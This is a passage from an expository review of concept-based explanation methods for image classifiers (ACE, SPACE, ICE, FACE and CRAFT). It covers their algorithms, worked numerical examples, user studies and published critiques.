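ACE cuts the photographs into segments with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an algorithm from 2012 that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. SLIC is a variant of k-means, which ACE also uses in a later step. K-means divides a set of points into $K$ groups. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

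In SLIC the points are pixels, each with three coordinates for colour and two for position. For $N$ pixels and $k$ segments, the centres start on a regular grid with spacing $S=\sqrt{N/k}$. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) gives the distance between a pixel and a centre as

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in the image, and $m$ sets how much position counts. SLIC searches only a window of $2S$ by $2S$ around each centre, which makes it fast.

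Suppose a pixel lies a quarter of $S$ from a centre whose colour differs by 30, and three quarters of $S$ from a centre whose colour differs by 5. With $m=20$ the distances are 30.4 and 15.8, so the pixel joins the segment with the more similar colour. With $m=60$ they are 33.5 and 45.3, so it joins the segment with the nearer centre. A large $m$ therefore produces compact segments that follow the grid more than the outlines in the picture, as *Learning Rich Representations For Structured Visual Prediction Tasks* (2019) illustrates.

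Ghorbani and colleagues ran SLIC three times on every photograph, for 15, 50 and 80 segments. In a 300 by 300 pixel image, the segment centres start about 77, 42 and 34 pixels apart. The large segments can contain whole objects, and the smaller ones parts and textures. Neural networks that label every pixel would have drawn more meaningful regions, but they need more computation and most cannot work at several resolutions. However, some SLIC segments are meaningless or mix several things.

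### From segments to ranked concepts

The 50 photographs of a class yield about 7,250 segments. Inception-v3 accepts only rectangular pictures of a fixed size, so ACE fills the space around each segment with grey (a pixel value of 117.5, which the network's input scaling turns into zero). It then resizes the result without preserving its proportions, which makes a tall, narrow segment as wide as it is high.

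The network then processes each of these pictures, and ACE records the activations at "mixed_8", a late layer. Earlier research had found that distances between activations in late layers of ImageNet networks correspond well to how similar pictures look to people. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose "mixed_8" as a compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

K-means divides the activation vectors into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also drops clusters that are too rare to describe the class, such as a patch of grass that fills many segments of a single police van photograph. A cluster survives in any of three cases:

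- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- They come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and the cluster has more segments than there are photographs.
- The cluster has more than twice as many segments as there are photographs.

With 50 photographs, the last two rules require more than 50 and more than 100 segments respectively, so they must apply to the clusters before ACE trims them to 40. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain, so ACE discards at least 86% of them.

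Finally, ACE ranks the remaining clusters by TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other importance score could take its place.

### Jerseys, logos and carousel lights

Many of the top concepts were what a person would expect. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked high, but the asphalt didn't, even though it appears in almost every picture of the class. For carousels, the lights ranked above the seats.

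The result for "basketball" was less expected, because the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48. An analyst choosing concepts by hand might never have tested jerseys. But TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, so ranking first doesn't mean that jerseys raise the logit more than the ball does.

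Some concepts looked like duplicates. For example, one class had separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether ACE should have merged them. They also found clusters with no visible theme, but none of these were among the five most important concepts of a class.

### Tests with people

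Ghorbani and colleagues tested the coherence of ACE's concepts by asking 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. In 15 questions the images came from ACE's concepts, and in another 15 they came from human-labelled concepts in the Broden dataset. The participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the Broden questions correctly.

In a second experiment, 30 participants saw four segments of one concept beside four random segments from images of the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept's segments 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

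The high scores show that ACE's clusters look uniform, but the tasks were easy. Four similar segments stand out beside four random ones even if nobody can tell what the similar ones depict. Agreement in naming is better evidence that the clusters are meaningful, but it's much lower.

ACE did less well in a later, harder test. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* showed 41 people a picture with one region highlighted, together with five concepts of the same class, and asked which concept the region belonged to. For ACE's concepts on a ResNet-50, participants chose correctly 42.93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They considered 45.66% of the concepts recognisable, or 37.83% when counting only concepts they had described differently from the others in the question. Near-duplicates like the three oceans make this task difficult, though they don't interfere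 with spotting an outlier.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) measured whether explanations help people predict a network's output for new images. They divided the accuracy of participants who received explanations by the accuracy of those who received none, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Task | ACE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased network | 1.15 | 1.34 |
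| Leaves that are hard for non-experts | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.78 | 0.90 |

ACE helped a little on the first two tasks, but it helped less than ordinary heatmaps on all three. Both retests come from papers that propose a competing method, so their tasks may not favour ACE. Still, they come closer than the odd-one-out test to measuring whether an explanation serves its purpose.

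### Removing, adding and stitching concepts

To check the importance ranking, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes, segmented them and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then removed the concepts from the images in order of importance. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. In the reverse test, they started with no concepts and added them, and the top five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Later papers call these tests c-deletion and c-insertion, and many record the logit instead of the accuracy.

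A further experiment placed examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image, 100 times per class. The network assigned more than 80% of these stitched images to the right class for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes, compared with 0.1% by chance. Jerseys, zebra skin and the pattern of a king snake each seemed to be enough for the network to identify the class. The arrangement of the parts therefore matters little for many classes, which agrees with other evidence that such networks rely heavily on local texture.

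The stitching experiment is good evidence that the top concepts contain what the network needs, but weak evidence about their order, because all four appear together. In the retest on ResNet-50, c-insertion with ACE's concepts gave nearly random accuracy. The retest averaged over ten classes and used a different network, but it suggests that the original success doesn't carry over to every setting.

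### Networks and classes where ACE fails

ACE uses the classifier's activations to measure how similar two segments are, but not every classifier's activations are suited to this. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) applied ACE to networks trained on CIFAR and on QuickDraw, a collection of simple sketches. The clusters were almost entirely inconsistent, mixing background with unrelated parts of objects. The paper explains that a network needs training on something like ImageNet before its activations can replace human judgement of similarity. The segments were also poor because the images were too small to yield more than about five useful segments each, and the sparse line drawings contained little detail for SLIC to segment.

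Incoherent clusters can also occur on ImageNet. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, ran ACE on GoogLeNet and obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 classes. Many of the "tiger cat" concepts were patches with no common theme, and the one with the most negative score showed tiger stripes. When the researchers looked at the pictures the network had misclassified as tigers, they found actual tigers labeled "tiger cat". The confusing output had led them to errors in the dataset, but an analyst couldn't have known from the clusters alone whether the labels, the network or ACE was at fault.

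### Grey fill and distorted shapes

The padding and resizing cause problems. Grey padding adds a uniform area and a sharp outline in the shape of the segment, and the network's filters respond to both, so two segments may land in the same cluster because their outlines are similar. Resizing can make a small hole and a large one the same size, or turn a circle into an ellipse. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted this distortion and said that the method works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportion. Resizing can even help with ordinary photographs, as when ACE grouped two car windows although one was twice as big as the other.

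Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, point out a further problem in ACE's last step. ACE trains each CAV to separate segments, which have grey surroundings and distorted proportions, from random whole photographs, which have neither. The linear classifier can tell the two sets apart by the processing alone, so the CAV may partly represent grey fill. TCAV's significance test wouldn't detect this, just as it wouldn't detect a meadow behind the horses.

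The supplement to *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports a test of how much the processing of segments matters. The paper's method excludes the area outside a segment from the network's calculations. Replacing this with grey fill worsened the c-deletion and c-insertion results, whether the segment stayed at its original size or was enlarged by ACE's cropping and resizing. Cropping leaves less grey, so it should have done better than grey fill at the original size, but the two were about equal. The paper concludes that distorting scale and proportions is also harmful. This is plausible, since the distortion may have cancelled the benefit of less grey, but the test doesn't measure the two effects separately.

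### Segments that ignore the network

In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (2026), Boubekki and Clemmensen object to how ACE segments images. SLIC uses colour and position and ignores what the network has learned, so in their view ACE explains image regions rather than the network's internal concepts. They add that a network trained on complex photographs probably behaves abnormally on isolated pieces. CONE-SHAP, a 2021 variant that replaces the TCAV score with one from game theory, has the same faults because it segments images in the same way. Boubekki and Clemmensen prefer to cluster the activations of whole images. Their argument against ACE is brief and includes no experiment on the method.

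The first objection is partly unfair, because ACE uses the network's activations to group the segments and its gradients to rank them. But the network does not influence which regions are available to group. If the network responds to the boundary between two colours, SLIC will tend to cut along that boundary and put the two sides in different segments. Clustering the segments cannot then recover the feature. Cracks in concrete, one of the test cases for SPACE, are an example.

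### SPACE: keeping the scale

Posada-Moreno and colleagues designed SPACE for quality control in factories, where the camera is fixed and size carries meaning. A small hole in a metal part may be normal and a larger one a defect. Their method changes every step of ACE except the TCAV score:

1. SPACE cuts each image into a grid of $n_s$ by $n_s$ square patches and computes a Grad-CAM map for the class. It scores each patch by the average of the map over those pixels where the map is above zero, and keeps the top 10%.
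2. It repeats each patch $n_s$ times in both directions until the copies fill the network's input. This needs no grey and no resizing.
3. It reduces the activations of these tiled images to the 30 directions in which they vary most. It then clusters them with OPTICS, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and, unlike k-means, doesn't need to know their number in advance.
4. For the random pictures that TCAV requires, it tiles random patches from the other classes in the same way, so that the tiling can't distinguish the two sets.

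The scoring rule favours small features. A patch with 5 of its 100 pixels at 0.9 and the rest at zero scores 0.9, more than a patch with 0.5 everywhere. Posada-Moreno and colleagues say this makes the selection robust to noisy maps. By the formula, though, one bright pixel would put an otherwise empty patch near the top.

The researchers compared SPACE with ACE on three public defect datasets, training three kinds of network ten times on each. They then inspected every concept and counted it as aligned if it showed the defect that defines the class. The table gives the average share of aligned concepts for ACE with its original three resolutions and for SPACE with a 5 by 5 grid.

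| Defect | Network | ACE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks in concrete | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Coloured marks on metal nuts | VGG-16 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Red marks on leather | VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

SPACE is ahead in every row, but its results depend on the grid size. With 8 by 8 patches, its share for the metal nuts fell to between 0.43 and 0.70. SPACE also returns far fewer concepts. For the nuts, it found one per run with the 5 by 5 grid, whereas ACE found about ten. Two to four of ACE's concepts showed the defect marks, and the rest were irrelevant.

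Alignment is also a doubtful measure of a good explanation, because concepts score well when they match what the researchers expected the network to use. If the network relies on something else, a method that correctly reports this gets a low score.

The importance scores are stronger evidence against ACE. Cracks are the only notable feature in the concrete pictures, and the VGG-16 had a test accuracy of 99.9%, so it must have used them. In each of two runs, SPACE found a single concept, cracks, with a TCAV score of 1. ACE's crack concepts scored at most 0.61, and most scored close to 0, which would mean that cracks count against the class "cracked". Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute ACE's results to the combination of segmentation, padding and resizing. SPACE changes all three, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

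### The casting moulds

The most useful result came from a manufacturer's photographs of cast metal parts, 141 with defects and 139 without. The typical defect was a pinhole, a tiny pore in the surface. The network classified the whole test set correctly. SPACE found pinholes among the two most important concepts, but it also found a yellow line along an edge and letters on the back of the part. All concepts that passed the significance test scored at least 0.71.

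An expert at the company explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The network had learned to recognise the mould, which would not help it find pinholes in parts from other moulds. It still got a perfect test score because the test pictures came from the same two moulds.

ACE also found the yellow line, inside large segments, but none of its concepts isolated the pinholes or the letters. Someone relying on ACE would have concluded that the network used only the line. Either method would have revealed a problem in this case, but SPACE gave a more complete account. SPACE would have scored worse on the alignment measure for finding the line and the letters.

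SPACE requires patches at least as large as the features of interest, so the user needs some idea of their size. Tiling also creates seams where the copies meet. Posada-Moreno and colleagues expect these to do little harm in quality control, but advise against the method when the images already contain similar breaks. An image made of 25 copies of a patch is arguably no closer to the training data than a segment on a grey background. Preserving scale is also less useful for photographs in which the same object appears at many sizes, and the comparison with ACE included no such dataset.

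### One cluster per segment

K-means assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, even if the segment shows two things. Suppose the "wheel" cluster is centred at $(4, 0)$ in a space of two activations and the "asphalt" cluster at $(0, 4)$. A segment showing the lower half of a wheel and the road beneath it might have the activations $(2.2, 1.8)$. This is slightly closer to the wheel centre, so k-means assigns the segment to "wheel" and doesn't record the asphalt. The segment is still far from the wheel centre, so ACE will probably discard it as an outlier.

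Fel and colleagues criticise ACE for assigning each segment to only one concept and for losing information when it discards outliers. Both criticisms also apply to SPACE, which drops 90% of the patches before clustering and assigns each patch to at most one concept.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* why ACE is hard to check. ACE treats a concept as either present in a segment or absent, and there is no practical way to recover the original image's activations from the clusters. An analyst therefore can't feed the concepts back into the network to see whether they reproduce its prediction. ACE's output won't show whether it has missed a feature, even one that accounts for half of the logit.

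## ICE and FACE: factorising the feature maps of whole images

In *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Miller and colleagues (2020) described a method they later named ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations). ICE uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to factorise the feature maps of whole photographs, instead of cutting the photographs into regions. Unlike with ACE, an analyst can turn the resulting concepts back into activations. FACE, a method from 2025, changes the factorisation so that the concepts also preserve the network's predictions.

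### One row for every position

At each cell of a layer's feature maps, the activations of all channels form a vector, and ICE treats every such vector as a separate data point. For $n$ photographs with maps of $h$ by $w$ cells and $c$ channels, it stacks the vectors into a matrix $V$ with $nhw$ rows and $c$ columns. A hundred photographs with 7 by 7 maps give 4,900 rows. NMF then splits the matrix into

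$$V = SP + U,\qquad S\ge 0,\; P\ge 0,$$

choosing $S$ and $P$ so that the residual $U$ is as small as possible, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The analyst sets the number of concepts. Each concept has one row in $P$, which is its direction in activation space, and one column in $S$, which records how strongly the concept is present at each position.

The method needs non-negative activations, which ReLU ensures. Since $S$ and $P$ have no negative entries either, concepts cannot cancel one another. The photographs usually come from one class, but ICE can also factorise two classes together, for instance to explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

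With $P$ fixed, ICE can compute the scores for any new photograph. A concept's scores form a heatmap when laid out on the grid. ICE illustrates a concept with the photographs that have the highest average score, highlighting the cells that exceed 0.5 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. The highlighted area is only approximate because receptive fields are so wide. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a method for detecting attempts to fool biometric systems, makes its concept heatmaps in a similar way, from the scores at each position under a fixed concept matrix.

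### From concept scores to the logit

If only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the feature maps, the concepts' weights are exact. Let $W$ be the column of output weights for a class and $b$ the bias, a constant that the output layer adds. Pooling averages the rows of $V$, so the logit is

$$y = \mathrm{GAP}(V)W + b = \mathrm{GAP}(SP+U)W + b.$$

Every row of $S$ is multiplied by the same matrix $P$, so it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after that multiplication. This gives

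$$y = \mathrm{GAP}(S)\,PW + \mathrm{GAP}(U)W + b.$$

The concept weights are therefore the entries of $PW$. For any image, raising a concept's pooled score by 1 raises the logit by that concept's weight. The term $\mathrm{GAP}(U)W$ is the part of the logit that the concepts do not explain, which ACE does not provide.

A concept's effect varies between photographs in earlier layers, so ICE estimates it by averaging the directional derivatives along the concept. TCAV uses the same derivatives but counts how many are positive. Zhang and colleagues still recommend the last layer, where the weights don't need to be estimated.

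As an example, take a single photograph with a 2 by 2 grid and three channels, for which two concepts reproduce the activations exactly:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&0&2\\0&3&0\\2&3&1\end{pmatrix}}_{V}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{S}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P}.$$

Let the class weights be $W = (1, 0.5, 2)$ and the bias zero. The first concept's weight is $2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 4$ and the second's is $3\cdot 0.5 = 1.5$. The columns of $S$ average 1 and 0.5, so the logit is $4\cdot 1 + 1.5\cdot 0.5 = 4.75$. The original activations give the same logit, since their channels average 2, 1.5 and 1, and $2 + 0.75 + 2 = 4.75$.

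The contributions, 4 and 0.75, add up to the logit, whereas Visual-TCAV's attributions overlap.

The weights alone can be misleading, though, because doubling a row of $P$ and halving the matching column of $S$ doubles the concept's weight without changing the product. Unless all rows of $P$ have the same norm, an analyst should compare contributions (weight times pooled score) rather than weights.

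### What k-means loses

K-means, the clustering algorithm in ACE, handles the same four positions less well. With two clusters, the best division puts the first two positions in one cluster, centred at $(3, 0, 1.5)$, and the last two in the other, centred at $(1, 3, 0.5)$. Because k-means assigns each position to a single cluster, the fourth position, which contains both concepts, gets the same description as the third, which contains only the second concept. The first two positions also share a description, although the activations of one are twice those of the other.

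The errors cancel when averaged over these four positions, because each centre is the mean of its cluster, and the reconstructed logit is still 4.75. They might not cancel in a different photograph. If every position had the activations $(2, 3, 1)$, the true logit would be 5.5. NMF would reproduce it, but k-means would replace each position with $(1, 3, 0.5)$ and give a logit of 3.5. A third cluster could represent this mixture, but other mixtures would then need clusters of their own.

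### How well the concepts reproduce predictions

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and allows negative values. They applied each method to the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Each time, they replaced the feature maps with the method's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. They recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same, considering only the top five classes, and the relative change in the correct class's logit.

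PCA did best on both measures. NMF was a close second, though the gap widened as the number of concepts grew, and k-means was worst. This order isn't surprising. K-means amounts to a factorisation in which every row of $S$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so an ideal NMF can reconstruct its training data at least as well. PCA is less constrained still, because it allows negative values. The experiment shows that the order holds for predictions as well as activations, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

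The number of concepts matters more when several classes share them. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, rebuilt ICE for a ResNet-50 trained on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. They explained groups of 4 to 14 species with 5 to 30 concepts. On average, predictions from ICE's reconstruction matched the network's on 88.93% of the photographs. With five concepts, agreement fell steeply, to 20% or less for the larger groups. Beyond about 15 concepts, it hardly improved.

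Mutahar and Miller also trained a decision tree on ICE's pooled scores, so that people could follow a chain of questions such as whether the bird has a yellow body. They found the trees easier to understand than ICE's weights, but the trees agreed with the network only 78.71% of the time. With five concepts, the trees still agreed with the network more than 50% of the time, which was better than ICE's weights did.

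### Can people recognise the concepts?

PCA's better reconstructions are of little use if people can't recognise its concepts, so Zhang and colleagues tested how well 157 online participants could recognise the concepts from each method. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. Five example images represented each concept. Participants answered 5 practice questions and then 15 test questions. Each participant saw concepts from only one of the three methods and one of three settings.

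| Network and photographs | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give 20%. NMF was clearly better than PCA in every setting ($p < 0.001$). Its advantage over k-means was significant for Inception-v3 ($p = 0.019$) but not for ImageNet with ResNet-50 ($p = 0.159$) or for the bird images ($p = 1.00$). With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues fairly conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from k-means.

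All three methods worked on positions in the feature maps, so the k-means groups had none of ACE's grey padding or distorted proportions. The study therefore compares ways of grouping, not ICE with the whole of ACE. The questions were also fairly easy. The photographs came from the 10% of test images that activated the concept most, so the study gives little evidence about recognising a concept that is only faintly present.

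Participants' impressions were a poor guide to how well they did. With Inception-v3, those who saw PCA's concepts reported 76.0% confidence but were right 40.0% of the time, while those who saw NMF's concepts reported 69.3% confidence and were right 62.6% of the time. Ratings of how satisfying or complete the explanations were differed little between methods.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why NMF does well on both tests. Suppose one direction in activation space stands for "mouth" and another for "eyes". PCA measures from the average of the data, so its directions can point towards negative activations, which mean nothing after ReLU. K-means finds sensible directions but may use two clusters for weak and strong versions of the same one. NMF measures from zero, so it can represent both versions with a single direction. This explanation fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues illustrate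 it with a drawing and don't test it.

### ICE does not use SLIC

The rows of ICE's matrix are positions in the feature maps of whole photographs, so there are no segments to pad. Bianchi and colleagues are mistaken when they write, in their 2026 paper on ABC, that ICE, like ACE, segments photographs with SLIC and pads the segments with a default value. Other papers describe the method correctly. Fel and colleagues write that it decomposes "internal feature maps", and Boubekki and Clemmensen contrast methods that factorise activations with ACE's use of SLIC.

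Bianchi and colleagues rely on this mistake when they argue that ICE suffers from padding artefacts and ignores what the network focuses on. The padding criticism applies to ACE but not to ICE. The second criticism is also doubtful, because positions where the network barely responds have activations near zero and add little to the squared error, so strong responses dominate the factorisation. Strong responses may still be irrelevant to the class, but the weights $PW$ address that.

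Bianchi and colleagues are right that the user has to choose the number of concepts, and this choice can affect which concepts are found as well as their level of detail. Adding an eleventh direction to PCA leaves the first ten unchanged, but NMF recomputes all of them, so a concept that looked convincing among ten may be missing among eleven.

### FACE: preserving the prediction as well

NMF tries to reproduce activations and takes no account of which ones the classifier uses. In the worked example, an error of 0.5 in the second channel's average would change the logit by 0.25, while the same error in the third channel's average would change it by 1. The squared error is identical in both cases. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a penalty for changing the prediction. In ICE's notation, FACE minimises

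$$\tfrac12\|V-SP\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where $p$ holds the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and $q$ those from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two agree. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts against the activations.

Like ICE, FACE builds on NMF, but its rows represent crops rather than positions in whole photographs. It cuts each photograph into 64-pixel crops, as CRAFT does, and averages each crop's feature maps into one row. The penalty therefore preserves predictions for crops. Starting from a rough factorisation, FACE adjusts $S$ and $P$ by gradient descent and sets any negative entry to zero after each step. The network stays frozen. The whole process took about half a minute for 1,500 photographs on one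 graphics card.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total change in the class probabilities:

$$\sum_c |p_c-q_c|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The sum is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no overlap. The inequality holds for any pair of distributions, so it applies to ICE as well as FACE, and a method benefits only to the extent that it makes the divergence small. For FACE's average divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet, the limit is 0.66, which would still allow a third of the probability to move to other classes.

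Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on two networks, using 25 concepts per class. They used correctly classified photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, five classes of COCO (everyday scenes) and four attributes in CelebA (celebrity portraits). The table gives the ImageNet results for ResNet-34. Here c-deletion measures accuracy instead of the logit, and higher scores are better for both c-deletion and c-insertion.

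| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the activations | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| KL divergence | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| C-insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| C-deletion | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |

ICE reproduced the activations best but the predictions worst, which supports treating the two as different goals. FACE also had the lowest divergence and the highest insertion and deletion scores on the other datasets and on the second network, MobileNetV2. Its lead in divergence was small in the table but larger elsewhere. On ImageNet with MobileNetV2, for example, FACE's divergence was 0.221 and CRAFT's was 0.400. For COCO photographs of trains, the ResNet-34 kept all its correct labels with FACE's reconstructions but only 40% with CRAFT's.

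In the same setting, ACE scored far lower than ICE for c-insertion (0.691) but slightly higher for c-deletion (0.510 against 0.484), so better reconstruction evidently doesn't ensure a better ranking of concepts.

### Does the penalty explain FACE's results?

FACE's own tests raise doubts about the penalty. Bhusal and colleagues repeated the ImageNet analysis with values of $\lambda$ from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{20}$:

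| $\lambda$ | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 0.302 |
| $0.1$ | 0.420 |
| $1$ | 0.476 |
| $10^{5}$ | 1.744 |

At $10^{-25}$ the penalty is practically absent, and no stronger penalty in the sweep lowered the divergence, which the penalty is supposed to reduce. None of the divergences in the sweep reached the 0.220 of the main comparison. The paper reports that a penalty of $10^{-5}$ clearly improves insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence that stays the same to three decimal places.

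According to Bhusal and colleagues, strong penalties do harm because it is difficult to match probabilities for 1,000 classes at once. The penalty looks more useful on CelebA, where the network has only four classes. The scores there kept improving up to a $\lambda$ of about $10^5$, and FACE's divergence with ResNet-34 was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT and 0.212 for ICE.

The starting point of the factorisation had a much larger effect. FACE normally starts from matrices computed by singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix. For the ImageNet class "golf", replacing these with random numbers raised the divergence from 0.09 to 1.49 and cut the c-deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39. This is only one class, but the drop is larger than the average gap between FACE and ICE. Some of FACE's lead may therefore come from its starting point or its optimiser.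 Comparing FACE with ordinary NMF under otherwise identical conditions would show whether it does.

The exact form of the penalty also seems to matter less than the guarantee implies. Replacing the original penalty with one on squared differences between logits lowered c-deletion from 0.891 to 0.824, still above CRAFT's 0.752.

FACE also requires the user to tune $\lambda$ for each dataset, and the effect of a large value varies by class. With values of 1,000 or more, accuracy on the reconstructions dropped sharply for "church" and "chainsaw" but not for "parachute". The method works only on convolutional networks.

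Bhusal and colleagues ran no user study, so it isn't known whether the penalty makes concepts harder to recognise. In their examples, FACE sometimes ranks less obvious features first. For rabbits it ranks body fur first, whereas CRAFT ranks the head first, and for "gray hair" it highlights facial features. Bhusal and colleagues interpret these as the features the network relies on. A network could well infer grey hair from an older face, but the deletion scores they cite are averages over whole datasets and don't confirm any single example.

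## CRAFT: factorising the activations of image crops

FACE takes its use of image crops from CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022. CRAFT collects pieces of photographs, as ACE does, but finds concepts in them by NMF, as ICE does. The pieces are square crops, which fill the network's input without grey padding. CRAFT also adds a way to split a vague concept into narrower ones, a new importance score, and heatmaps that show where a concept lies in a picture.

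### From photographs to a concept bank

CRAFT starts with the photographs that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label. If the network labels some snowy driveways as "shovel", CRAFT includes those photographs when analysing that class. Fel and colleagues want to understand the network rather than the people who labelled the data, and they warn that keeping only correct predictions could hide biases. FACE, by Bhusal and colleagues, keeps only correct predictions, so it can't learn concepts from a class's false positives.

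CRAFT then cuts square crops from each photograph and enlarges them to the size of the network's input. A crop 64 pixels wide covers 8% of a photograph 224 pixels wide and becomes 3.5 times as wide and as tall. Since all crops have the same size and shape, the enlargement preserves relative scale and proportions, unlike ACE's resizing.

Fel and colleagues justify enlarging the crops on the grounds that modern training methods already use cropped images. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which uses a similar procedure to compare networks, makes the same argument. The argument is reasonable for networks trained on random crops, but it does not justify the enlargement for a network trained only on whole photographs.

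The network processes each crop up to a chosen layer, and CRAFT applies global average pooling to the feature maps. With $n$ crops and $p$ channels, this gives a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. NMF approximates it with $r$ concepts:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-UW^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept's direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Fel and colleagues call $W$ the concept bank. They used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

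For the class "chain saw", the most important concepts on a ResNet50V2 appeared to be the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. A network with random weights produced very different concepts, mostly groups of crops with similar colours, so the trained network's concepts do not come only from the cropping and the factorisation.

Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for finding localised concepts, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom would count as two concepts. This criticism seems mistaken. ICE's rows contain channel activations but no coordinates, and a convolutional filter responds to grass the same way wherever it is. The activations of the two patches could differ because wide receptive fields take in their surroundings, but not because of position alone.

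CRAFT has an advantage over ICE here. An ICE row may depend on much of the photograph around its cell, whereas nothing outside the crop can affect a CRAFT row, and a person looking at the crop sees everything the network received.

### Concepts in a new photograph

CRAFT finds the concepts in a new photograph by keeping $W$ fixed and minimising $\tfrac12\|g(x)-uW^{\mathsf T}\|^2$ over the coefficients $u\ge 0$, where $g(x)$ is the photograph's pooled activations. This is a non-negative least squares problem, which is much easier to solve than the factorisation.

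Suppose that a layer has two channels, that the concepts have the directions $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and that the photograph's activations are $(2,0)$. Without the constraint, the solution is $u=(4/3,\,-2/3)$, which reproduces the activations exactly but contains a negative amount of the second concept. With the constraint, the second coefficient is 0 and the first is

$$u_1=\frac{2\cdot 2+1\cdot 0}{2^2+1^2}=0.8 .$$

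The reconstruction is then $(1.6,\,0.8)$, so the two concepts don't fully explain this photograph.

Fel and colleagues used this step on a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what they call "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow. The network had apparently treated the spacesuit's trousers as ski pants. The crops and heatmaps make this reading plausible, and editing the trousers in the picture could have tested it.

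The concept bank comes from enlarged crops, but the new image is usually a whole photograph. A wheel that filled the network's input as a crop may be 3.5 times smaller there, so its activations may not match the direction that NMF learned. In the FACE experiments, CRAFT reconstructed activations less accurately than ICE. The difference in scale could be one reason, though those experiments didn't isolate its effect.

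### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Users of ACE or ICE have to choose one layer in advance. Late layers tend to merge things that belong to the same class, because the network only needs to separate the classes by the end. A concept from a late layer can therefore combine features that a person would keep apart.

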